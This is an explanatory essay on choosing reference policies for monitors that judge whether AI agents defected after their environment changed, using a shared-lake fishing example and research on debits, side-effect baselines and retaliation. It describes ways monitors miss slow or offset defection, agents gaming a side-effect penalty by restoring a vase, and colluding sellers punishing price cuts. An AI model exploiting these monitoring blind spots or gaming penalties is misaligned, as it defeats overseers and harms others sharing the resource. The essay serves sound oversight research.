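# Choosing the reference policy for judging an AI agent after its environment changes

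## What a reference policy is and why a changed environment makes the choice matter

A reference policy is a stand-in for good conduct. A monitor compares what an AI agent (software that chooses and carries out actions with some independence) did with what the reference policy would have done in the same situation, and judges the agent by the difference. While the agent works under the conditions in which people approved it, the choice of reference may matter little, because following the agent's habits, serving the interests of those around it and obeying the written rules often mean taking the same action. When the environment changes, these can mean taking different actions, so the monitor has to choose among them, and the same behaviour can pass or fail depending on the choice.

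### Agents, policies and social dilemmas

The terms "state", "reward" and "policy" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. A state describes the situation at one moment, and a reward is a number that scores how well the agent did at that moment. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Unlike a record of past behaviour, a policy also specifies what the agent would do in situations that have not arisen yet, so it can serve as a standard for judging behaviour in them.

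In a Markov game, several agents share an environment, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all of them do. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines the two-player version by its states, the actions open to each player, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward function for each player.

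Many of these games are social dilemmas, in which joint cooperation gives the best total but each agent can gain by exploiting the others' restraint. *Translucent Players* (2014) lists the depletion of natural resources, climate protection and price competition as everyday examples. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the conditions for two players who each either cooperate or defect. Let R be the payoff to each when both cooperate, P the payoff to each when both defect, T the payoff to a lone defector and S the payoff to the cooperator they exploit. The game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and the players have at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0 meets every condition and has both motives.

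Lerer and Peysakhovich define defection as behaviour that benefits the agent but harms its partner by a larger amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the two moves is labelled defection from the start, but most real settings have no such move. Leibo and colleagues argue that in those settings cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies, not single actions, and usually come in degrees, so a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold on a continuous measure.

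### The monitor's problem

Agents that learn under different conditions behave differently, and some conditions can make them more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a game where either player could fire a beam at the other. Two hits removed the rival for a while but earned no direct reward. Agents trained where apples were scarce and removal lasted longer fired much more often than agents trained where apples were plentiful. The experiment compared agents trained separately in each setting rather than following one agent through a shortage, but it gives a monitor good reason to re-examine an agent's behavior when resources shrink.

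A change in an agent's behaviour is not a reliable sign of wrongdoing. An agent may behave differently because the new conditions justify it under the cooperative standard in force, which is legitimate adaptation. It may also behave exactly as before while the same actions have begun to hurt others. A monitor who flags every departure from past behaviour will raise false alarms (verdicts against compliant agents). One who keeps updating the idea of normal to fit recent behaviour risks missed defections (verdicts that clear agents who defected). *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports this trade-off in simulated groups of agents. Fixed baselines flagged legitimate learning, while adaptive baselines missed an agent that defected slowly enough.

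### A lake before and after a change

Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 fish. After each period, the remaining fish multiply by a growth factor g, up to the limit of 100. Each agent's reward is its catch. The set-up follows *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether agents run by language models can share a resource without destroying it. That paper measured fish in tons and set g = 2.

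Piatti and colleagues define the sustainable catch as the most the group can take and still find as many fish next time. For a stock of h fish, this is the largest x for which g(h − x) ≥ h, so x can be at most h(1 − 1/g). This limit grows with h, so the group does best by keeping the lake full, at h = 100.

- Before the change g = 2, and the largest lasting catch is 100 × (1 − 1/2) = 50. The group leaves 50 fish, which double to 100, and each agent takes 10.
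- After the change g = 1.25, and the largest lasting catch is 100 × (1 − 1/1.25) = 20. The group must leave 80 fish, which grow back to 100, and each agent can take 4.

The formula determines only the totals. Splitting them equally is an added convention, which is natural when the five agents have the same needs. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximise the players' summed payoff, but they also warn that other standards, such as an aversion to inequality, may fit other cases better.

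If all five agents keep taking 10 each after the change, the stock falls from 100 to 62.5 and then to about 15.6 (the arithmetic allows fractions of a fish), which is too little for the third period's catch of 50. Even one agent that keeps taking 10 depletes the stock, though more slowly. If the other four take 4 each, the group takes 26 a period, and by the seventh period the lake holds fewer than 26 fish.

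The case is also a social dilemma. If one agent takes 10 fish for a single period while the others take 4 each, the next period opens with 92.5 fish. To refill the lake, the group must again leave 80, so it can take only 12.5, or 2.5 each, 1.5 less than usual. Over the two periods, the agent that overfished gains 4.5 fish and the other four lose 6 in total. Before the change, a catch of 10 reduced nobody's later catch.

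An agent's behaviour can also change without causing harm. If the growth factor had risen to 4, the group could have taken 75 fish a period, or 15 each, and an agent could have raised its catch by half without depriving anyone.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version of this lake in which capacity can shrink. The stock doubles in every condition, but the lake's capacity stays at 100 in one and declines to 65 or 56 in the other two, which lowers the sustainable catch from 50 to 32.5 or 28. Groups of five language-model agents with no power to pass laws exceeded the sustainable catch in an average of 20.8% of rounds in the stable lake, and in 59.8% and 54.4% of rounds in the two shrinking lakes.

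This may be an attempt to survive rather than exploitation brought on by scarcity. Each of Rehm's five agents needs 7 units a round, from its catch or its savings, to stay in the game. Together they need 35, which is more than either shrunken lake can replace. In the smallest lake an equal sustainable share is 5.6, so an agent that takes 7 is overfishing but may be taking only what it needs to survive. A monitor who had only the count of excessive rounds couldn't tell exploitation from survival, and would have to decide what an agent in that position ought to do before judging it.

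### Three readings of "compliant"

The choice of reference policy depends on what we mean by "what would a compliant agent have done?" If we mean what the approved agent used to do, we need a frozen reference, the agent's own policy from before the change, kept unaltered. If we mean what serves the group now, we need a retrained reference, a policy newly optimised for a stated cooperative objective in a model of the changed environment. If we mean what a careful person would do, we need a human reference, the recorded or modelled behaviour of people who meet a stated standard in the same situation. If we mean what a written rule would require, we need a rule-based reference, conduct derived from written rules or a formula.

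The table applies these to an agent that still takes 10 fish after growth has slowed. It assumes that the lake is full, that the frozen policy takes 10 whenever the lake is full, and that the retrained policy aims for the largest sustainable total catch, split equally. The human entry is an invented example in which careful fishers have noticed thin catches and cut back to 7 while they find out why.

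| Reference | Catch per agent after the change | Verdict on a catch of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10 | No departure |
| Retrained | 4 | 6 too many |
| Human (careful fishers) | 7 | 3 too many |
| Rule: "no more than 10 each" | Up to 10 | No departure |
| Rule: "leave enough for the lake to refill", in equal shares | Up to 4 | 6 too many |

The agent is the same in every row. An agent that cut its catch to 4 would get the opposite treatment. It departs from the frozen reference by 6 fish, so a monitor who treated any such departure as misconduct would accuse the one agent that had adjusted correctly.

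The two rules in the table were equivalent before the change, and people or agents who state a norm may not notice that they hold both. In a transcript from *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), one agent had taken 20 tons while the others took 10 each. The agents then agreed on a limit of 10 because that would leave 50 tons, which would double to 100 by the next month. Once growth slows, an overseer who enforces the limit will still approve a catch of 10, but one who checks whether the stock will return to 100 will not.

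A rule may also conflict with the group's interest by design. Rehm let some groups write binding laws, often limits on catches, but the software that checked each law rejected any limit that would leave an agent with less than the 7 units it needed. In the smallest lake, the sustainable share was 5.6 units for each of the five members, so agents without savings could not have made that share the legal limit for everyone. An agent could therefore obey every valid catch limit and still help to empty the lake.

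### What a verdict can establish

A verdict reached in this way shows that the agent departed from a standard, and it can include how large the departure was and in which periods it occurred. With further calculation, it can also include the debit, which is the agent's estimated gain from taking its action instead of the reference's. The verdict should always name the reference so that readers can check the claim, as in "took 6 more fish than a policy retrained for the largest lasting catch" rather than just "defected."

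It does not establish intent. An agent may still take 10 because it doesn't know that growth has slowed, because it is following a limit that nobody has revised, or because it is knowingly profiting from the others' restraint, and the catches look the same in every case.

A good record from before the change doesn't settle the matter either. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with two trained agents in a T-shaped maze, where the type of floor always matched the side of the reward. Both agents went to the correct side about 99% of the time. When the researchers moved the reward independently of the floor, one agent still found it in 99.6% of runs, but the other found it in only about half, because it had learned to follow the floor. The same confusion can arise with the lake. An agent that has learned "take 10"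 and one that has learned "take a fifth of what will grow back" leave identical records as long as g = 2. The first will overfish after the change, and its old habit is enough to explain this without assuming a wish to exploit.

In law, a bad outcome alone does not establish intent. Duff's account, cited in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), holds that a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn a related idea into a test of behaviour, which guarantees the outcome by other means and checks whether the agent still acts as before. Extending their test to the lake would mean giving the agent 6 fish a period from elsewhere. If its catch then dropped to 4, it had intended to get the extra fish. The others' losses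 would probably count as a side effect, which this definition treats as unintended even if the agent foresaw it. The agent's behaviour could still count as defection without intent, because that finding compares gains with losses, and the others lose their fish either way.

Ward and colleagues report one difficulty with the test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the prompt added that the user already knew how to make it. Read mechanically, this change means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added words also named the explosive, so GPT-4 may have refused only because they made clear what the text was. A monitor faces the same ambiguity when they announce that growth has slowed and then see catches fall.

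Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a policy does not split uniquely into a goal and a method of pursuing it. A clumsy agent with one goal can behave exactly like a skilful agent with another, and watching the agent in more environments does not remove the ambiguity. Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent adapts almost perfectly to any change, though they say it is unclear whether this holds for language models. When a single case gives too little evidence either way, the method in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) generates and tests similar hypothetical scenarios, up to a limit the user sets. It can reach that limit without an answer.

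## Measuring how far the agent departed from the reference

After choosing a reference policy, a monitor must decide how to measure the agent's departure from it. This means deciding whether to compare actions or consequences, at what point the reference policy hypothetically replaces the agent, and how the other agents would have behaved if it had. These decisions arise with every kind of reference, and any of them can reverse the verdict on the agent.

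### Actions or consequences

In the simplest test, the monitor compares the agent's action with the one the reference policy would take in the current state and flags any difference. This requires no model of the future, but it flags even differences that affect nobody.

A consequence-based test asks what the difference was worth. The debit comes from approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), a strategy that Lerer and Peysakhovich built for two-player social dilemmas. Ordinary tit-for-tat starts by cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the partner's last move. Most games have no labelled move to copy, so amTFT estimates how much the partner gained by not following a cooperative policy, trained beforehand to maximise the two players' summed reward:

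debit = Q(s, observed action) − Q(s, reference action)

Here s is the current state, and Q is the total discounted reward the partner can expect if it takes the given action now and both players follow the cooperative policy afterwards. Only the current action differs between the two terms, so the debit isolates the effect of that action.

Lerer and Peysakhovich estimated it with paired rollouts:

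1. If the observed action matches the reference action, the debit is zero.
2. Otherwise, the program simulates an even number of copies of the game from the current state, for a fixed number of turns.
3. In half of the copies the partner begins with the observed action, and in the other half with the reference action. Both players then follow the cooperative policy.
4. The debit is the partner's average total reward in the first half minus its average in the second.

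An amTFT agent adds up these debits and cooperates while the total stays below a threshold. Once the total crosses the threshold, the agent plays a selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then resets the total to zero and cooperates again. A monitor can use the running total and the threshold without the punishment. A higher threshold tolerates more error in the estimates but lets an agent keep small gains.

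Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins, where two players move around a 5 × 5 board collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. They compared amTFT with Grim, a rule that switches permanently to selfish play as soon as the partner's action differs from the one the cooperative policy would take.

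| Strategy | Average score when paired with itself |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 |
| amTFT | 63 |
| Grim (any differing action counts as defection) | 2 |
| Always selfish | 2 |

Grim did no better than constant selfishness because it classified cooperators as defectors. Against players that always cooperated, it averaged 109 points while they averaged −56, the same as they scored against a selfish player. Grim misclassified them because different actions can have equal outcomes. A cooperative partner may reach its coin by going left and then up when the reference policy would go up and then left. Both routes take the same time and harm nobody, so the debit averages zero, but an action test counts the first step as a defection.

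Even with this tolerance, a selfish player earned only 32 points against amTFT, about half of the 65 that a cooperator earned. However, these results come from the game in which the policies trained, so they support comparing consequences in general but do not show how accurate a debit is after the environment changes.

Rollouts take a lot of computation and depend on an accurate simulator. A monitor might prefer to train a network to estimate Q directly, but Lerer and Peysakhovich found this difficult. Their cooperative policies never took the partner's coins, so ordinary training gave the network little basis for estimating the value of taking them, and these are the actions that matter most. Any bias in the estimates also accumulated from period to period. They got a usable estimate only after further training in which the learner mixed cooperative, selfish and random play, and it still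 worked less well than rollouts.

The debit also measures only the agent's gain and ignores harm to others. An agent that wrecked its neighbours' nets for no benefit would have a debit of zero or less. Defection also requires a larger loss to others, so a monitor should record everyone's rewards in the same rollouts. A recent successor, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), simplifies the amTFT switching rule and measures the loss to the observer. It computes how much less value the partner's action brought the observer than the observer's own cooperative policy would lead it to expect. The observer uses its own policy because it has no access to the partner's. This is reasonable when the two have similar roles and abilities, but it would misjudge a partner whose situation called for different conduct. The calculation also sums over every possible action,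 so the set of actions must be finite.

### When only the outcomes are visible

A monitor who cannot observe actions may have to judge by realised rewards. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) tested this in a game where two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point and swim to the other side, where they mature and are worth 3, so a cooperative agent leaves the young ones alone. Each agent compares its total so far with a threshold set near the 10th percentile of totals earned with a cooperative partner in simulated games. The agents cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped selfish partners from exploiting them.

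This method handles rare, large losses poorly. In a version of the video game Pong where the scorer gained 1 point and the opponent lost 2, it performed about as well as amTFT, which judges an action by its expected effects. Peysakhovich and Lerer then replaced the certain loss of 2 with a 10% chance of losing 20, which kept the expected harm the same. In games of 1,000 steps against a selfish opponent, the outcome-based agent now scored 12.2 points less than a selfish player would have, while amTFT scored 3.1 points less.

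Human reviewers may make the same mistake. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment in which one person chose between a die that usually split money fairly and one that usually did not. Participants who judged that person relied heavily on how the die fell, and less on which die the person had picked.

The monitor also has to simulate the threshold again after the environment changes. When growth slows in the five-agent lake, a fair catch falls from 10 fish to 4 through no fault of the agents, so a threshold simulated under the old conditions would flag every agent.

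### The debit in the lake

Paired rollouts give the debit for the earlier case in which, after the change, one agent takes 10 fish from the full lake and the other four take 4 each. The reference is the retrained policy. In both rollouts, all five agents follow it from the second period on, which refills the lake immediately.

| Catch per agent | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
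| Deviating agent, observed action | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Deviating agent, reference action | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Each other agent, after the observed action | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Each other agent, after the reference action | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The debit is 12.5 − 8 = 4.5 fish, less than the others' combined loss of 6, so the action counts as defection. Restoring the stock reduces the group's catch by 7.5 fish in the second period, more than the 6 extra fish caught in the first.

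The same proportions hold for other amounts, as long as the group can refill the lake in one period. If an agent takes e too many fish, the next stock is 1.25e lower, and each of the five agents gives up 0.25e to refill the lake. The agent that overfished keeps 0.75e of its extra catch, and the other four lose e in total.

The rollouts have to run long enough to include the repair. If the monitor stopped after one period, the deviating agent would appear to have gained 6 fish with no loss to anyone. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that rollouts can safely stop once the current action can no longer affect rewards. In a real fishery, an action may keep affecting rewards for years.

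Suppose the monitor sets a threshold of 10 fish. A single catch of 10 adds 4.5 to the total, and the monitor lets it pass as a possible error. If the agent takes 10 again, the lake holds only 92.5 fish and the reference catch is 2.5, so the excess is 7.5 and the new debit is 5.625. The total reaches 10.125 and the monitor flags the agent. An agent that took 4.5 fish every period would cross the threshold in the twenty-first period. Accumulation therefore detects slow overfishing that could stay under a limit on each catch indefinitely.

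Accumulating debits can also let an agent offset later defection with earlier restraint. In amTFT a negative debit lowers the total, so an agent that took only 2 fish for ten periods would lower its total by 20 and could then overfish for several periods without crossing the threshold. A monitor can prevent this by letting good conduct cancel earlier debits but never letting the total fall below zero.

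### Choosing the branch point

The debit branches at the current step, so it takes the present state as given and evaluates only the latest action. The monitor could instead branch at the moment the environment changed and estimate what the present state would be if the reference policy had acted since then.

Research on side effects has studied this choice for another purpose, to train agents that do not disrupt their surroundings while they carry out a task. The training penalises the difference between the actual state and a baseline state. The baseline usually represents an agent that does nothing, whereas a monitor would put the reference policy in its place, so the findings apply here by analogy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

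- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

Using the starting state as the reference penalises the agent for changes it did not cause. In one simulation, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Penalties that measured lost options against the starting state led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat it and change the world irreversibly. A monitor who compares catches with those from before the growth rate fell similarly blames the agents for the drop in the growth rate.

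The inaction baseline avoids this problem, but throughout the episode it compares the agent's situation with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for removing a vase from a belt before the vase fell off and broke. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, saving it counted as a lasting departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removed the incentive to put the vase back, because it compared each action only once, when the agent took it.

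But the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to prevent damage it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open its front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalised for this danger when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open brings no further penalty and closing it does not reduce the earlier one. In a baseline that branches at the start, the vase stays intact, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. The 2018 paper favoured the stepwise baseline, but the 2020 paper recommends branching at the start.

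Neither choice distinguishes closing the door, which reverses a by-product of the errand, from returning the vase to the belt, which reverses the purpose of the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that the problem is unsolved and requires a new baseline.

In the lake, the difference appears when an agent overfishes and then stops. Suppose one agent takes 10 fish in each of the first two periods after the change, then follows the reference. The other four agents follow it throughout.

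| Period | Stock at the start | Reference catch for that stock | Agent's catch | Debit | Reference catch if nobody had overfished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 10 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 92.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 5.625 | 4 |
| 3 | 90.625 | 2.125 | 2.125 | 0 | 4 |

A monitor who branches at each step and looks only at the third period finds nothing wrong, although the other agents are catching about half of what they should. If the monitor branches at the change instead, all three periods are compared with a history in which the lake stayed full. In that comparison, the agent has caught 22.125 fish instead of 12, and the others have together caught 13.5 fewer.

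A monitor that branches at the change can miss overfishing if it compares actions. In the imagined history, the reference policy takes 4 fish in the third period because the lake is full. An agent that takes 4 from the real, depleted lake matches that action exactly but still overfishes by 1.875. The imagined history is the right standard for the total harm since the change, but to judge the latest catch, the monitor needs the action the reference policy would take with the actual stock.

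In this example the two approaches give the same total. The stepwise debits add up to 4.5 + 5.625 = 10.125, and branching at the change gives 22.125 − 12 = 10.125. This agreement depends on the monitor never clearing its total and on the other agents following the reference throughout. If a second agent had also overfished, branching at the change would have mixed its damage with the first agent's. Summing stepwise debits separates the two agents' damage better, because each debit starts from the state the agent faced at that step.

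### Chance and chaotic environments

An imagined history must also specify how chance events turn out. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They argue that to judge whether the agent interfered, we should compare its actions with what would have happened on that particular occasion, rather than with an average over all occasions. A simulator can do this by using the same random numbers in both histories, but they say it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator.

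Even with the same random numbers, the comparison fails in a chaotic environment, where a tiny disturbance grows until the two histories are very different. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any action then looks like a large departure from the baseline. A boat that crosses a lake may change the later position of every fish in it. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes under each policy instead of two single histories, though they knew of no method that did so. Debits from rollouts partly do this, because they compare average rewards over many simulations. Lindner and colleagues also discuss describing the state more coarsely, which helps only if the disturbance doesn't reach the coarser features. In the lake example, the monitor would record the size of the fish stock but not the position of each fish.

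The choice of reference policy also matters. Krakovna and colleagues note that if the baseline is inaction, an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would have crashed and spilled it anyway had the agent done nothing. Any reference policy that performs badly in the new conditions lets the agent avoid penalties for harm in the same way.

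### What the other agents would have done

Each rollout includes the other agents, so the monitor must also assign them policies. In amTFT, both players follow the cooperative policy after the action under test. In the lake example, this means everyone cuts back at once to refill it. This repairs the damage with the smallest loss to the group, so it gives a low estimate of the harm.

The answer is different if the other agents would not adjust. Suppose that after the one catch of 10, all five agents take 4 fish every period regardless of the stock, perhaps because a written limit allows it. The lake starts the second period 7.5 fish short, and the shortfall grows by a quarter each period. Through the twelfth period, everyone still catches 4, and the deviating agent is 6 fish ahead with no visible loss to anyone. In the thirteenth period, the lake holds fewer than 13 fish, too few for the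 group's catch of 20, and the fishery collapses.

The first calculation measures how much the overfishing would harm a group that responds well, and the second how much it would harm a group that doesn't respond at all. The cooperative continuation is usually fairer for assessing the agent's own action, because it doesn't blame the agent for the others' failure to adjust. To estimate the danger to the lake, the monitor needs to predict how the others will actually behave.

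### Retaliation that looks like defection

An agent may withhold cooperation because another agent defected first. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 4 and the exploited cooperator gets 0. A defects while B cooperates in the first round, and B defects while A cooperates in the second. Against a reference that always cooperates, A and B have identical records, since each gained 1 point by defecting and reduced the other's payoff by 3. Against tit-for-tat, only A departed from the reference, since tit-for-tat prescribes B's defection in response to A's.

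The reference needs memory to tell these cases apart. If the state describes only the present position, a policy that depends on the state alone cannot respond to what another agent did earlier. Lerer and Peysakhovich make this point about the game Coins, where the board does not show who took whose coins. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that a policy without memory can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while one bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat or for grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection.

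That memory should affect which action the reference prescribes, but adding retaliation to the rollouts can hide the original defection. If the simulated B punishes A in the second round, A earns 4 + 0 = 4 instead of 3 + 3 = 6, so A appears to have lost 2 points by defecting. The monitor would then clear A because B was going to punish it. The cooperative continuation in amTFT avoids this by measuring what A would have gained if B had kept cooperating.

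Even amTFT has only part of the memory a monitor needs. While an amTFT agent is punishing its partner, it adds nothing to the partner's debits, so the partner's selfish moves during that time don't count against the partner. But the agent doesn't track its own lapses, so if it defects by mistake and the partner punishes it, it can mistake the punishment for a new defection. A monitor who observes both agents can keep a total for each and check which one crossed the threshold first.

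The monitor also has to decide how much retaliation to allow. Too little may fail to protect cooperation. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, grim trigger deters defection when players value the next round at more than 1/2 of the present one, but tit-for-tat, which punishes for only one round, requires more than 2/3. If players value the next round at 0.6 of the present one, a player facing tit-for-tat does best by alternating between defection and cooperation. Retaliation can also go on too long. After a single mistake, two tit-for-tat players can take turns punishing each other indefinitely, and every move after the mistake would match a tit-for-tat reference.

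Retaliation over a shared resource also harms bystanders. Suppose the reference catch is 2.5 fish, one agent takes 10, and a second agent retaliates by taking 10 in the next period. The second agent's excess of 7.5 fish deprives each of the other four agents of 1.875. The offender bears a quarter of this harm, and three agents who did nothing wrong bear the rest. A reference with memory might allow the retaliation as far as it hurts the offender, but there would have to be a separate reason to allow the other 5.625 fish.

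When the record is long enough, the monitor can test whether an agent's defections depend on what others did. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) compares the probabilities of an agent's actions after another's cooperation with those after another's defection, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% of the time after defection scores 0.7, and one that defects equally often in both cases scores 0. An agent with the reverse pattern, cooperating 20% of the time after cooperation and 90% of the time after defection, would also score 0.7, so the monitor has to check in which case the agent cooperates more.

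The test also depends on labelling the other agent's defections correctly. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if up to a share α of the labels are wrong on each side, the smallest difference that retaliation is guaranteed to produce shrinks by 2α. Their definitions of defection include departing from a known cooperative path and, in their experiments, falling on the wrong side of the median of recent actions. After an environmental change, the old path may be out of date, and if the whole group starts overfishing, the median will shift with it.

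Retaliation can also support harmful cooperation. Sivachandran and Paleja studied simulated sellers that learned to keep prices high and to punish any seller that undercut the others. Two sellers scored 0.88 on a scale from 0 (the competitive outcome) to 1 (full collusion). Training that penalised retaliation and added invented examples of unpunished price cuts reduced the score to below 0.01. A seller that cuts its price defects against the other sellers but benefits its customers. A monitor who counted only the sellers' rewards would flag the price cut and excuse the punishment, so the rollouts also have to include the customers' losses.

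## Using the agent's policy from before the change

A match with the frozen reference, the agent's own policy from before the change, shows that the agent still behaves as it did when people approved it, but not that this behaviour suits the new conditions. In states the old policy never encountered, its choice of action may depend on accidents of training.

### Building and querying the reference

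The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the change, save everything that determines the agent's actions. For a neural network, this means the weights and the contents of any memory. For an agent that runs on a language model, it also means the model version, instructions, tools and sampling settings. If nobody saved the policy, fit a model to the records of what the agent did in each state.
2. After the change, collect the states the agent meets and query the saved or fitted policy on each of them.
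3. Check which of these states the old data cover.
4. In the covered states, compare the two actions or calculate a debit. Treat the other states separately.

Querying puts the old policy in the middle of a history it did not produce, which can make it fail. Déletang and colleagues trained two agents to walk down a corridor and turn towards a reward. A floor tile at the start, which soon passed out of view, showed which way to turn. Both agents almost always turned correctly. When the researchers pushed them to the opposite wall partway along, an agent with internal memory still turned correctly in 99.6% of runs. An agent without memory had relied on which wall it was near to keep track of which way to turn. After the push, it turned correctly in 10.7% of runs with one kind of tile and 0.4% with the other. A monitor who queried this agent from the pushed position would mistake its errors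 for approved behaviour.

Fitting a model to records also requires assumptions about what kind of agent produced them. In another experiment, Déletang and colleagues saw an unknown agent collect a red pill in one room, and asked what it would have done if the gate to a different room had opened instead. They trained one agent to prefer red pills and another to prefer green, and used the two to model the unknown agent. Under this model, the unknown agent had a 99.2% probability of taking the red pill in the other room too. That figure assumes the agent was one of these two types. They conclude that claims of this sort about an agent that can't be queried are meaningful only with a suitable population of similar agents.

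### What speaks for it

Somebody has already examined the frozen policy in operation and accepted it. A newly trained policy may score better in a simulator, but it has no record of actual use. The frozen policy also requires no new objective or training, and the monitor only has to run it once for each state to compare actions.

The agent also cannot shift this reference afterwards. Suppose an agent starts with a catch of 10 fish and raises it by 2% each period, reaching 20.4 after 36 periods. A monitor that compares each catch with the previous one never detects a departure of more than 2%, while comparison with a frozen baseline of 10 shows that the catch has doubled. Adaptive baselines failed to detect this kind of slow defection in the simulations by Helm and colleagues.

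This protection begins only when the monitor saves the policy. If the agent was already taking too much when people approved it, the excess becomes part of the standard.

### Two errors in the lake

When growth slows in the five-agent lake and all five agents keep taking 10, the stock falls from 100 to 62.5. The frozen policy also takes 10 from a full lake, so every agent passes the comparison in the period when the damage occurs. The comparison therefore misses harmful overfishing, which is also defection if the agents know that growth has slowed.

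Now suppose the growth factor stays at 2, but the lake's capacity doubles to 200 and restocking fills it. The group can take 100 fish and leave 100, which double to 200, so each agent can take 20. A frozen policy of "take 10" falsely flags an agent that takes 20 as taking 10 too many.

Looking at consequences corrects the false alarm in the larger lake but not the error in the slow-growing one. If one agent takes 20 fish from the larger lake and the others take 10 each, 140 remain, which is more than enough to refill it. The agent's debit is 10, but the others lose nothing, so the catch does not count as defection. In the slow-growing lake, the observed action and the reference action are identical, so the debit is zero by definition, however long the rollouts run.

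The frozen policy may also preserve habits that no longer serve a purpose. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent only in rooms where it needed a key to open a closed door and reach a reward. When the door was open, the agent still fetched the key first. Another agent, trained with both open and closed doors, appeared to fetch the key only when it needed it. If a monitor used the first agent's policy as the frozen reference, an action test would flag an agent that had learned to walk straight through an open door.

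### States the old data do not cover

Every old record from the lake shows a stock of 100 and a growth factor of 2. At least three rules fit those records perfectly, but they prescribe different catches after the change.

| Rule | Stock 100, growth 2 | Stock 100, growth 1.25 | Stock 62.5, growth 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take a tenth of the stock | 10 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Take a fifth of what will grow back | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |

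An agent that takes 8 fish from a stock of 62.5 is therefore 2 below the reference, 1.75 above it or 5.5 above it, depending on which rule the old policy followed. To identify the rule, the monitor needs the policy itself or old records from other states, because more records from the full lake would not distinguish between the rules.

The middle column shows how a coverage check can fail if it looks only at the stock. In the first period after growth slows, the lake still holds 100 fish, so the state looks familiar and the frozen policy seems safe to use. The state has to include the growth factor, which the monitor may not be able to observe in advance. The monitor can also check whether the environment still responds to actions as it used to. In the old data, 50 remaining fish always became 100. When they become 62.5, the monitor can detect that the old data no longer describe the lake,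 but by then the group has already overfished once.

### How a saved network extrapolates

With a saved network, the monitor doesn't have to guess which rule fits, because the network outputs a catch for a stock of 62.5 even if that stock never came up in training. But the people who approved the network never saw this behaviour and may not have wanted it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use the term goal misgeneralisation, which they credit to Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues, for an agent that stays competent in unfamiliar situations but pursues an unintended goal. This happens when the unintended goal earned as much reward in training as the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers a true goal and a substitute that call for different actions in a share α of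 situations in training and a larger share β in use. The risk is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one. In the lake, "take 10" and "keep the lake full" called for the same action in every period before growth slowed, so α was zero. Afterwards they conflict in every period, so β is one.

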